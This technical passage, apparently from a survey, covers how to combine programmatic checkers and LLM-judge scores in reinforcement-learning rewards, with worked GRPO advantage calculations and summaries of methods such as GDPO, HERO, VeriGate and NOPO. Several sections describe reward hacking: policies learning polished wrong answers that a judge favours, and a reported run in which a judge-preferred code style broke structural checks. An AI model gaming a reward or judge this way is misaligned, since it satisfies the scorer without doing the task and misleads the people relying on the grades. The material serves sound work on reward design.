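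*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much seeing the source helps a judge find marked errors in a text. When a small language model decided whether each complaint identified the error, seeing the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. When the judge only had to quote the flawed passage, it got credit for 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it. Without the source, the judge quotes so much of the text that it covers most of the errors, but it is worse at identifying what is wrong.

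Bhattarai and colleagues' policy raised its rubric score on unseen questions from 26.1% to 71.7%. The same judge produced the training rewards and this score, so the increase could partly reflect habits that this judge rewards even when they don't improve the answer. The study had only one training run and no comparison with human graders. The gains on independent benchmarks, though smaller, are better evidence. Accuracy rose by 8.7 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and by 2.8 points on MATH. Before training, the model scored 25.2% on GPQA, about what guessing would achieve on its four-option questions, so some of that gain may come from giving answers in the expected form.

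### Routing the half-life answer

The half-life task can be divided as follows. The points are those of the rubric introduced earlier.

| Part of the answer | Who scores it | What the scoring model sees |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | Program | No model needed |
| Half-life within 2% of 10 minutes | Extractor, then program | The answer, but not the target |
| An uncertainty on the half-life (3 points) | Extractor, then program | The answer |
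| Background subtracted (4 points) | Judge | The code, the answer and a note about the detector |
| Conclusion stays within the data (2 points) | Judge | The answer and a description of the measurement |
| Source of the uncertainty explained (1 point) | Judge | The answer and a description of the measurement |

Checking the half-life requires a function that allows a tolerance, because RLR3's function for expressions tests mathematical equality and would reject 10.1 minutes. If the prompt requires the half-life to be given in minutes, in a separate field, ordinary code can read it without the extractor.

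Checking the uncertainty can move from the judge to the program because the criterion requires only a number, which the program can detect. Whether the uncertainty is reasonable would be a separate criterion, probably for the judge.

Background subtraction is harder to check. The program could compare a reported background rate with the true 50 counts per minute, but the code might print that rate without subtracting it, so the judge has to read the code.

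The notes given to the judge should leave out the half-life. RLR3 scores a whole rubric in one pass, with the same model acting as extractor and judge, so any target in the judge's notes is also visible to the extractor. Separate calls would prevent this but require more computation for every rollout.

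## What happens when checker and judge scores are added?

The simplest way to combine the two scores is a weighted sum. If w is the judge's weight and the two weights add up to 1, the reward is

r = (1 − w) · c + w · j.

The table applies this formula to the four half-life answers with two choices of w. The figures in parentheses are the resulting GRPO advantages.

| Answer | Checker | Judge | Reward, w = 0.5 | Reward, w = 0.7 |
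|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 (+0.54) | 0.58 (+0.11) |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 (+1.21) | 0.86 (+1.18) |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 (−0.29) | 0.63 (+0.30) |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 (−1.46) | 0.14 (−1.58) |

With equal weights, both correct answers outscore both wrong ones, and training suppresses C and D. With a judge weight of 0.7, C scores above A, even though C gives the wrong half-life. Both have positive advantages, but C's is almost three times A's.

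### When a wrong answer wins

Compared with A, answer C loses 1 − w on the checker and gains 0.5w from the judge, which scored it 0.9 against A's 0.4. C therefore wins when 0.5w exceeds 1 − w, which happens at any judge weight above two thirds. More generally, a failed answer outscores a passing one when

w · (difference in judge scores) > 1 − w.

Judge scores here run from 0 to 1, so two answers' judge scores can differ by at most 1, and a judge weight below 0.5 keeps every failed answer below every passing one. A weight below 0.5 no longer guarantees this if the judge uses a wider scale, such as 1 to 10, and nobody rescales the scores.

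Training can still reinforce a failed answer that ranks below every correct one, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean. If p is the share of rollouts that pass and j̄ is the mean judge score, a failed answer with judge score j has a positive advantage when

w · (j − j̄) > (1 − w) · p.

In the half-life group, p is 0.5 and j̄ is 0.575, so C's advantage turns positive at a judge weight of about 0.61, before C overtakes A. This threshold is lower when fewer rollouts pass. If only one rollout in eight passes, a failed answer that the judge scores 0.4 above average has a positive advantage at any judge weight above 0.24. If none pass, the right-hand side is zero, so every failed answer with an above-average judge score has a positive advantage.

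Adding the judge's score can help when every answer to a hard problem fails, because the judge can still score C's careful analysis above D's. But it does harm if the judge merely gives better writing a higher score, because the policy then learns to produce polished wrong answers.

### The gradient leak

In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that any reward component that gives failed outputs a positive score will create what they call a gradient leak. They train a model to write small software tools, each consisting of a Python function and a schema that tells another model how to call it. An early version of their reward added three scores: up to 1 for a structural check, up to 1 for the share of test questions answered correctly with the tool, and half of a judge's score. If the schema named a function that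 was missing from the code, the structural check gave the tool 0, but the judge only halved its own score. A broken tool with a judge score of 0.4 would therefore still earn 0.2.

A broken tool can receive a positive reward and still have a negative advantage, however. According to Tam and colleagues' own derivation, training reinforces the broken tool only if its judge score is more than twice the group's mean reward. For a judge score of 0.4, the mean would have to be below 0.2. In a group of eight, a single working tool with a reward of 1.5 raises the mean to 0.21 even if the other six tools get zero reward, so training suppresses the broken tool. The average reward in the logged run was between 1.36 and 2.12, so groups with such low means were probably uncommon. The claim holds in groups where nearly every rollout fails. In other groups, the judge's partial credit reduces the penalty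 for a broken tool but doesn't reverse it.

The run did go wrong between the fifth and seventh steps, when the share of rollouts that failed the structural check rose from 2.6% to 28.6% and the average reward fell from 2.12 to 1.40. But the leak is an unlikely cause, because the training code ended failed rollouts before the judge scored them, so they should have received no credit from the judge.

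Tam and colleagues also give an explanation that fits the log better. The judge gave high marks to code split into several functions, and at first such code passed the check. The policy then wrote more and more of it, until the name in the schema often matched none of the functions. If this is right, the judge's scores caused failures by rewarding a style in answers that passed, and withholding the judge's score from failed answers, as Tam and colleagues recommend, would not have prevented them. They also rewrote the judge's instructions to penalize code in which the named function doesn't do the work itself, which might have prevented them. Both explanations rest on only seven steps of one run. The model that tested the tools also changed after the fifth step, although the tools that reached it did almost as well as before.

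### Nominal and effective weights

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a component affects the advantages only to the extent that its score varies within the group. Its effective weight is its weight in the formula multiplied by the standard deviation of its score in that group. For the half-life answers, the standard deviation is 0.50 for the checker and 0.29 for the judge, so if their weights in the formula are equal, the checker has about 64% of the effective weight.

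This share differs from prompt to prompt. If a fraction p of the rollouts pass, the standard deviation of the checker's pass-or-fail score is √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.5 when half pass, 0.24 when one in sixteen passes, and 0 when all or none pass. When one in sixteen passes, a judge whose scores vary as much as they do here has more effective weight than the checker.

When the checker gives every response in a group the same score, only the judge's scores affect the advantages. The judge's weight then makes no difference, because it scales both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation that GRPO divides them by. A weight of 0.01 gives the same advantages as one of 0.99, so lowering the weight doesn't reduce the effect of the judge's noise in these groups. As the policy improves and every response passes the checker in more groups, the judge's scores determine a growing share of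 the training signal.

A judge that gives almost every answer between 0.7 and 0.8 has little influence in groups where some answers pass the checker and others fail, even if its nominal weight is large.

Adding the scores also loses information. With equal weights, a correct half-life with a judge score of 0 and a wrong one with a judge score of 1 both earn 0.5. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO gives such answers the same advantage if the other rollouts stay the same, because the advantage then depends only on an answer's total score.

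### Normalizing each score separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalizing the scores before adding them. Their method has three steps:

1. Within each group, compute a separate advantage for each component k: Aₖ = (rₖ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ).
2. Add these advantages using the chosen weights: A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ.
3. Subtract the mean of A over the whole training batch and divide by its standard deviation, so that adding more components doesn't make the updates larger.

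Suppose a group has two rollouts and the reward is the sum of two pass-or-fail checks. Under GRPO, the better rollout gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it leads by one check or by both. (The value is 0.71 rather than 1 because Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation here.) Under GDPO, before its third step, the better rollout gets 0.71 for leading by one check and 1.41 for leading by both.

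Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on calling software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method and averaged the results.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
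| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row shows a simpler remedy, GRPO without the division. This version distinguishes a lead of one check from a lead of two, but in this test the model never learned the format. GDPO's gain may have two causes. Normalizing the rewards separately probably preserved finer distinctions and also gave format more effective weight, since the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Rescaling the rewards under GRPO might have achieved part of the same gain.

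In mathematics, models were rewarded for answering correctly and for staying under 4,000 tokens. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.8% on the AIME competition before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO, and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO kept accuracy about the same while cutting the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%. Under GRPO, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps. On some other combinations of model and benchmark, GRPO was slightly more accurate. In a coding test with three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed about the same number of test cases, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

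All the rewards in these experiments came from programs. The closest evidence for judges is from Ye and colleagues, who trained a model to caption images with three rewards from a language model, which scored accuracy, coverage of a reference caption and writing quality. The trained model scored 52.0 on DCScore, a benchmark of correctness and completeness, when the rewards were normalized separately, and 38.0 when they were simply summed. The untrained model scored 43.3. The experiment had no pass-or-fail check of correctness, so it doesn't show how GDPO balances a judge against a checker.

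### What separate normalization costs

For the half-life answers, GDPO with equal weights gives advantages of +0.39 for A, +1.79 for B, +0.14 for C and −2.31 for D before the third step. That step rescales these values but doesn't change their signs, because the advantages in each group already add up to zero. Training therefore reinforces C, which has the wrong half-life, whereas it suppressed C under the plain sum with equal weights. This happens because normalization raises the judge's effective share from 36% to 50%. To suppress C, the developer would have to set the judge's weight below 0.47.

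A bigger problem arises when the judge's scores are nearly constant. Suppose the first two of four answers pass the checker and the last two fail, and the judge scores them 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71. If the differences of 0.01 are noise, the checker's result should decide the update. It does under a plain sum with equal weights, where the advantages are within 1% of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Under GDPO, the judge's scores become −1, +1, −1 and +1, as large as the checker's advantages, and the totals are 0, +2, −2 and 0. Noise has given the first answer, which is correct, the same advantage as the last, which is wrong.

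A lower judge weight limits the damage. With a weight of 0.2, the same four answers get +0.6, +1.0, −1.0 and −0.6. The lower weight also works when every answer passes, because GDPO's last step divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which doesn't cancel the weight within a group. For a hybrid reward, this may be a better reason to use GDPO than the finer distinctions. Another option is to add a small constant to each standard deviation, although this would also shrink small but real differences.

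GDPO doesn't make nominal weights fully reliable, because some rewards are much easier to earn than others. Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of overlong AIME answers changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. The policy learned to keep answers short at almost any weight because this is much easier than solving the problem. Lower weights had a steady effect only when Liu and colleagues gave the length reward to correct answers alone. The half-life rubric could have the same problem, since stating an uncertainty is easier than finding the right half-life.

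### Weights in practice

Published weights vary widely. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) gives the judge's score nine times the weight of the checker's. The team trains a model to predict what a computer environment, such as a terminal or a website, will return after an agent acts. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The average rating is multiplied by 5 to give a score between 5 and 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and scores it 0 or 25.

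If these are the weights for a prediction that has both scores, passing the check is worth 2.5 points. A failed prediction then outscores a passing one if its average rating is at least 0.56 higher on the five-point scale, which is plausible for a persuasive wrong prediction. But the program's effective weight may be far more than a tenth. In a group where half the predictions pass, the program's effective weight exceeds the judge's if the standard deviation of the average ratings is below 0.28.

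The Qwen Team describe the program as an anchor against reward hacking and report that training with the combined reward was stable. Two alternatives did worse. In one, the judge chose which of two predictions was closer to the real output, and in the other, it decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Both changed the judge's task, so the comparison doesn't show whether 9:1 is a good ratio.

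Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SciGen-Verifier*, change the weights during training. Their policy decides whether a scientific drawing is correct and explains its decision. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, a program compares the decision with the right one, and a model scores how many points of a rubric the reasoning covers. The weights depend on m, a moving average of the policy's accuracy:

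- checker weight = α · m^ρ
- judge weight = β · (1 − m)^ρ

The constants α and β set the maximum weights, and ρ sets how sharply the balance shifts as the policy's accuracy changes. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5 and ρ is 1. At 20% accuracy, the checker's weight is 0.2 and the judge's is 0.4. At 80%, they are 0.8 and 0.1. So the judge's reward for thorough reasoning matters most while the policy is usually wrong, and the checker's score dominates as the policy improves.

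Chen and colleagues require α to be larger than β so that the rubric can't dominate, but this guarantees the checker a larger weight than the judge only when accuracy is at least 50%. With the constants above, the judge's weight is larger at any accuracy below one third. This may rarely matter in their training, because the policy had already learned from examples and its decisions had only two possible values.

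The first stage raised the accuracy of the decisions from 80.1% to 83.6%. After a second stage, which also rewarded the explanations and suggested corrections, accuracy reached 86.3%, compared with 82.7% when Chen and colleagues skipped the first stage. They also report that the changing weights were more stable than withholding the rubric reward from wrong decisions. But the ablation removes the whole first stage, so it supports rewarding the reasoning but provides little evidence about the schedule, and fixed weights might have worked just as well.

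Including a component may matter more than its exact weight. Ye and colleagues varied the weight of the accuracy reward in their captioning system while keeping the other two weights at 0.3. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the DCScore from 41.2 to 50.8, but the score stayed between 50.8 and 52.8 for weights from 0.1 to 0.4. In the final version of Tam and colleagues' system, which treats the judge's score as a separate reward, removing the judge lowered accuracy on unseen reasoning tasks from 78.3% to 67.8% but made no difference on questions about images.

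### Letting the judge weigh the criteria

The rubric criteria within the judge's score also need weights. Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways to weight them. In the explicit version, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the weighted results. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding common mistakes 0.9. In the implicit version, the judge sees all the criteria with their importance labels and rates the whole answer from 1 to 10.

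The study used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Stronger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers.

The implicit version did best overall. Its relative gains over a judge that rated answers without a rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains show the value of having a rubric, not of implicit weighting. GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain could reflect that judge's scoring biases. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond because its questions are multiple choice.

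Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed weights give more control but can be brittle. The importance labels seem to have contributed little. In a further test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a policy trained without the labels scored 38.8% and one trained with them scored 37.2%, a difference small enough to be noise. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the less important criteria were worth including.

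The comparison didn't include programmatic checks, so for a hybrid reward it is only relevant to how j is computed. A developer could use the judge's overall rating as j and still add the checker's score with a fixed weight. Giving the judge the checker's result and asking for one rating would be simpler, but the penalty for a wrong half-life would then depend on the judge and might vary between answers. Even if the judge never sees the checker's result, it may lower C's overall rating for the wrong half-life, so the reward would penalize the same error twice. Separate criteria that leave out the half-life make this less likely.

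## When should a failed check override the judge?

A weighted sum lets a high judge score make up for a failed check. Developers who don't want that trade can limit what the judge adds once a check fails:

- A hard gate sets the reward of every failed answer to zero.
- A cap lets the judge grade failed answers but holds their reward at or below a ceiling.
- A lexicographic order ranks answers by the checker's result and uses the judge's score only to separate answers with the same result.

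The table applies these rules to the half-life answers, with GRPO advantages in parentheses. The gate and the cap modify the weighted sum with a judge weight of 0.7. In that sum, C scored above A despite its wrong half-life. The cap is 0.3, the lowest reward a passing answer can get at that weight. The lexicographic order comes from a weighted sum with a judge weight of 0.1.

| Answer | Hard gate | Cap at 0.3 | Lexicographic order |
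|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 (+0.59) | 0.58 (+0.40) | 0.94 (+0.95) |
| B | 0.86 (+1.34) | 0.86 (+1.42) | 0.98 (+1.04) |
| C | 0 (−0.96) | 0.30 (−0.62) | 0.09 (−0.92) |
| D | 0 (−0.96) | 0.14 (−1.20) | 0.02 (−1.08) |

All three rules put both correct answers above both wrong ones. Under the gate, C gets no credit for subtracting the background. The cap preserves some of the difference between C and D, but every failed answer with a judge score above 0.43 gets the same capped reward, so the policy gains nothing by improving it further. The lexicographic order keeps the full ranking, but the judge has so little influence that the advantages of A and B differ by only 0.09.

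A weighted sum is already lexicographic if the judge's range is worth less than one check. With a single pass-or-fail check, the judge's weight w must be below 0.5, the limit given earlier. If the checker runs k tests of equal weight, each is worth (1 − w)/k, so w must be below 1/(k + 1). With ten tests, the limit is about 0.09, and a judge with a weight of 0.3 could outweigh four failed tests.

Ranking the answers avoids having to weight the check against the judge. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, then shorter correct answers above longer ones, and uses a reward model's preference only among correct answers of similar length.

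Some rewards called lexicographic are not. *EvoIdeator* (2026) scores scientific ideas on five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. An idea that meets at least four primary criteria gets one point for each of them and nothing for the secondary ones. Any other idea gets a point for every criterion it meets. Under the published formula, an idea that meets all nine criteria scores 5, while one that misses two primary criteria but meets the other seven scores 7.

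Gates also help when one requirement is much easier to meet than another, as with the length limit in Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments. For this reason, *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess-playing language models, gives illegal moves the minimum score and grades only legal moves for quality.

### Separate bands for failed and passed answers

HERO, the method Tao and colleagues propose, uses a lexicographic order with adjustable gaps. Within each group of rollouts, it separates the answers that failed the check from those that passed. It then rescales the reward model's scores in each set so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If u is an answer's rescaled score, its reward is

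- −α + 2αu if it failed the check
- 1 − β + 2βu if it passed

The parameters α and β set the width of the two bands. When both are 0.1, failed answers get rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and passing answers get rewards between 0.9 and 1.1. D, C, A and B therefore get −0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.1, with advantages of −1.18, −0.78, +0.78 and +1.18.

The bands stay apart only if α + β is less than 1. Tao and colleagues' definition doesn't guarantee this, because it allows each parameter to be as large as 1. With both at 0.6, C would get 0.6 and A would get 0.4. The main experiments used 0.05 or 0.1, which leaves a wide gap.

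Rescaling discards the size of the differences between judge scores. A and B would get 0.9 and 1.1 whether the judge scored them 0.4 and 0.8 or 0.70 and 0.71. An answer that is alone in its set gets the bottom of its band, so the only correct answer in a group earns 0.9 however good it is.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight

w(σ) = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(−k(σ − σ̄))),

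where σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for that prompt, σ̄ is a running average of σ, and k sets how sharply the weight changes. Prompts on which the reward model sees large differences between answers count for more. Tao and colleagues give two sets of limits for the weight, 0.5 to 2 and 0.4 to 3.

### When every answer gets the same verdict

If every answer in a group fails, HERO's rewards run from −α to α, with α = 0.1. This range is small compared with the gap between the bands, but standard GRPO scales the differences back up when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The division cancels α, just as it cancels the judge's weight in a weighted sum.

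The judge's scores alone then determine the update, at full strength, and narrowing the band doesn't help. For judge scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71, the advantages are −1 and +1 with the division and −0.1 and +0.1 without it.

Tao and colleagues train with GRPO in the verl library, but they don't specify whether their version divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. If it does, the division would cancel HERO's prompt weights, because a weight that multiplies every reward for a prompt also multiplies the standard deviation. Yet they report that the weights raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on easy-to-verify tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math, the set of 250 awkward problems from their comparison of checkers and reward models. Either their version doesn't divide, or these gains are due to chance. The results don't settle which, because chance is a plausible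 explanation for the larger gain. The sampling error of a difference between two scores on 250 problems is about 4 points.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) provides some evidence for leaving the division out. In a test with a graded hybrid reward, removing the division made the reward rise faster and peak higher. The test was a diagnostic with a different policy and judge from the main experiments, and a higher reward doesn't prove better answers.

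Mixed groups have the opposite problem. The gap between passing and failing answers accounts for most of the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences in advantage among passing answers. Under HERO, the advantages of A and B differ by 0.39. If the failing answers, C and D, dropped out of the group, A and B would get −1 and +1, a difference of 2, so the judge's influence over passing answers would be about five times as large.

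*SLIC* (2026), which trains small models to design analog circuits, avoids this jump with a variant of GDPO's separate normalization. It computes one advantage by comparing valid and invalid designs across the whole group, and another by comparing performance only among designs that a simulator could measure. Invalid designs get a performance advantage of zero. If we apply this method to the half-life answers, using the judge's score as the performance measure at half weight, A gets +0.5, B gets +1.5, and C and D each get −1. The judge then has the same influence over A and B regardless of how many other answers fail. But like GDPO, the method tends to magnify tiny differences, which is riskier with a noisy judge than with a circuit simulator.

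### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time, after a brief warm-up on its own correct solutions. They compared HERO with each of its two components alone. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four easy-to-verify benchmarks and two hard-to-verify ones, where GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model | Checker | HERO |
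|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO did best in every row, but its lead over the checker on the hard tests shrank from 9.2 points to 2.3 when the training problems were hard to verify. False negatives could explain this, since a correct answer that the checker rejects can earn at most α. But the hard-to-verify training set must also include problems the model simply got wrong, because Tao and colleagues classified a problem as hard to verify if a generated answer failed the checker. With a second model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO's lead on the hard tests was instead larger after hard-to-verify training (34.6 against 27.8) than after easy-to-verify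 training (32.6 against 30.3).

Part of HERO's lead over the checker comes from the checker's weakness. When Tao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter language model with access to the reference answers as the only judge, the policy scored 62.5% on the hard tests after easy-to-verify training, 3.8 points below HERO, and 63.3% after mixed training, 0.8 points below HERO.

The ablations trained on easy-to-verify problems and used HardVerify-Math as the only hard test, where the full HERO method scored 73.2%. Grading only the failed answers, while giving every passing answer the same reward, produced 61.4% on the easy tests and 68.4% on the hard one. The comparison run, which apparently graded only the passing answers, reached 59.4% and 62.2%. Most of HERO's benefit therefore seems to come from the differences it preserves among failed answers, which a hard gate would erase. These differences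 may help because some failed answers are nearly right or because the checker rejected some correct ones, but the ablation can't separate the two explanations.

Narrow bands of 0.05 worked best on easy-to-verify tasks, while 0.1 or 0.2 worked better on mixed tasks, where more answers fail the check and the reward model matters more. Bands wider than 0.2 slightly lowered performance. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one brought no clear benefit. Scores rose from 62.0% to 62.8% on the easy tests and fell from 73.2% to 71.4% on the hard one.

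Plain weighted sums did worse. With checker weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, they scored 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9% on the easy tests and no more than 61.4% on the hard one. This probably doesn't show that a weighted sum must fail. The reward model's raw scores aren't capped at 1, and in one of Tao and colleagues' training runs their average exceeded 40. If the sums used raw scores, then even at a checker weight of 0.9, a response that failed the check would beat one that passed if the reward model scored it more than 9 points higher. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 before adding them would have made the comparison fairer.

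A hard gate can also improve on a checker alone. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward in which a wrong answer earns nothing, while a correct one earns 1 plus a bonus if its reasoning resembles an expert's solution more than the other correct answers do. The method measures resemblance by comparing how training on each text would change the policy's weights, so it needs no judge. On AIME 2026, single-attempt accuracy rose from 6.8% with GRPO to 8.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 8.0% to 9.2% for one twice as large. When Zheng and colleagues rewarded only resemblance, accuracy fell well below that of GRPO.

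### Essential criteria and critical violations

A rubric allows a developer to gate some requirements and not others. In RLR3, the method that routes each criterion to a program or a judge, Yu and colleagues label every criterion essential or additional. The reward is the weighted sum of the criterion scores, but it falls to zero if

- any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or
- two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1.

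Additional criteria therefore count only when the answer meets the essential ones, with an allowance for an essential criterion that it meets only in part. An answer that fails this gate gets no reward, even for the essential criteria it met. A judge scores some of the criteria, so it can also trigger the gate. If the half-life rubric made background subtraction essential and the judge overlooked the subtraction in B's code, B would get zero reward despite its correct half-life.

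Whether an answer passes RLR3's gate can depend on the other answers in its group, because RLR3 rescales each criterion's scores within the group before applying the gate. If all the scores lie below a threshold, RLR3 caps the rescaled scores at 0.5, so none of the answers can get full credit, but the best can still pass. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, similarity scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the gate treats the last as partly met. Scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 become 0, 0.33 and 1, so the middle answer fails even though its original score was above the threshold.

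Letting a failed check override the judge is easiest to justify when the failure does damage that good writing can't repair. In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a tutoring agent that maintains files, practice records and a profile of each student. In one case, a student asked for an explanation of conditional probability, and the untrained agent saved an accurate handout but then logged a learning event that updated the student's profile, although the student had submitted no work. A judge approved the teaching content in 169 of 180 trials, but 77 of those 169 failed the programmatic checks on the agent's records and workflow.

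The training reward is

R = (1 − C) · (0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J).

If a program finds a critical violation, such as a duplicate record or an edit to a protected file, the reward is zero and the judge doesn't run. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum in which checks count for 70%, split equally between the share of required changes that the agent made and the share of workflow rules that it followed. The judge's score for the teaching counts for the other 30%, so good teaching can compensate for lesser failures. If a task had five required changes, missing four would lower the reward by 0.28, while moving from the judge's lowest score to its highest would raise it by 0.30.

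Training raised the agent's category-weighted success rate from 51.5% to 80.7% on 60 separately written tasks. Success required both good content and correct records. The share of trials with good content stayed at 93.9%, while failures of required record checks fell from 63 to 1 in 180 trials. The agent learned to hold back more easily than it learned to judge when to act. On explanation tasks, where it should leave the profile alone, its successes rose from 13 to 30 in 30 trials. On diagnostic feedback, which requires some changes to the profile, they stayed at 12 in 30. The agent also became slightly worse at simple requests to update a profile or a reminder, with successes on each falling from 6 out of 6 to 4 out of 6.

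Wang and colleagues didn't train a version without the gate, so the graded checks may have contributed as much to the improvement. Their GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight rollouts earn the full reward and the eighth loses one of the judge's four points for clarity. Its reward is 0.9925 and its advantage is −2.47, the same advantage it would get for a critical violation. The gate determines the order of the rewards, but in a group like this the division penalizes a trivial fault as heavily as a corrupted record. Such groups were probably common near the end of training, when the average reward had reached 0.984.

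### What a gate costs

The reward for answer C depends only on its checker score of 0 and its judge score of 0.9. A correct analysis that reports the half-life as 600 seconds could get the same two scores. A weighted sum with equal weights would give that correct answer 0.45, and HERO would give it at most 0.1. A hard gate would give it 0, because the gate protects against fluent wrong answers by treating every checker rejection as correct.

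Whether a failed check should override the judge depends on q_neg, the probability that a rejected answer is wrong. For the best checker in Tao and colleagues' comparison, q_neg was 75%. That is too low to let a failed check override the judge, even though the checker accepted no wrong answers.

But the judge isn't always a better guide than the check. At one training step, Tao and colleagues measured how often their reward model scored a passing answer above a failed one from the same group. It did so 79% of the time on average, but in 13.7% of groups it did little better than chance. Some of the disagreements must be the checker's mistakes, but the groups near chance are a reason a developer might want the check to override the judge.

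A developer can make the gate more trustworthy by restricting what triggers it. For the half-life task, the gate could apply only when the program reads a number with a recognized unit and finds it outside the tolerance. Answers with a missing unit or a parsing error would go to the judge. Wang and colleagues similarly exclude rollouts affected by technical errors from training instead of giving them a reward of zero.

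Another drawback of a hard gate is that the policy learns nothing when every rollout in a group fails, because all the rollouts get the same reward. This happens often on difficult problems. If a policy solves a problem once in ten attempts, all eight rollouts in a group will fail 43% of the time. At one success in fifty, the figure is 85%. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often this happened with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Every rollout failed on 45.6% of the prompts in the MATH dataset and 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. After one pass of GRPO training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

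Verma recommends gating rewards for good behavior behind correctness but warns that an aggressive gate on a very hard task can leave the policy with no signal to start learning from. Verma's gate multiplies those rewards by f · σ(f), where f is the correctness score and σ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a correct one. Verma gives differentiability as one reason for the smooth curve, but GRPO never differentiates the reward. The smooth gate's benefit comes from partial credit, so it behaves like a hard gate if the checker returns only pass or fail.

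*VeriGate* uses a judge, a process reward model that scores each step of the reasoning, only when every rollout fails. If at least one passes and one fails, the checker's result alone determines the update, and if all pass, there is no update. When the judge is used, the method adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps and compares these totals across the group. Agrawal and colleagues report average accuracy gains of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

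The judge's scores never override a check that separates the answers, but they decide the reward on the problems where the judge is least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that their process reward model separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder datasets, especially DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores. Adding the scores of later steps to each step's own score could also favor long solutions. Ten steps that score 0.6 each give the opening step a total of 6, while five better steps at 0.8 give it only 4. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the policy gains nothing by raising the totals equally for every answer to a prompt, but the proof doesn't cover the case where one answer is longer than the others.

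### When only failure is informative

One-sided checks such as unit tests have a high enough q_neg to justify a gate, which leaves the question of how much to reward an answer for passing. Xu and colleagues measured two more examples. On logic puzzles, programs tested whether an answer obeyed the stated constraints. Every answer they rejected was wrong, but so were 73 to 78% of those they accepted. On olympiad mathematics, a language model that searched for errors was right in at least 95.8% of its rejections but caught at most 13% of the wrong answers.

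GRPO would reinforce every answer that passes such a check, including the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues' method, negative-only policy optimization or NOPO, trains only on the failures. For each failed answer, it minimizes

(2/β) · log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β),

where π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β controls how quickly the penalty fades. Once the policy has become much less likely than the reference model to give that answer, the penalty almost disappears. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of rollouts in the group that passed. If none passed, it skips the group, because suppressing every answer wouldn't indicate what the policy should do instead. In the half-life group, it would suppress C and D at half strength and leave A and B without any direct reinforcement.

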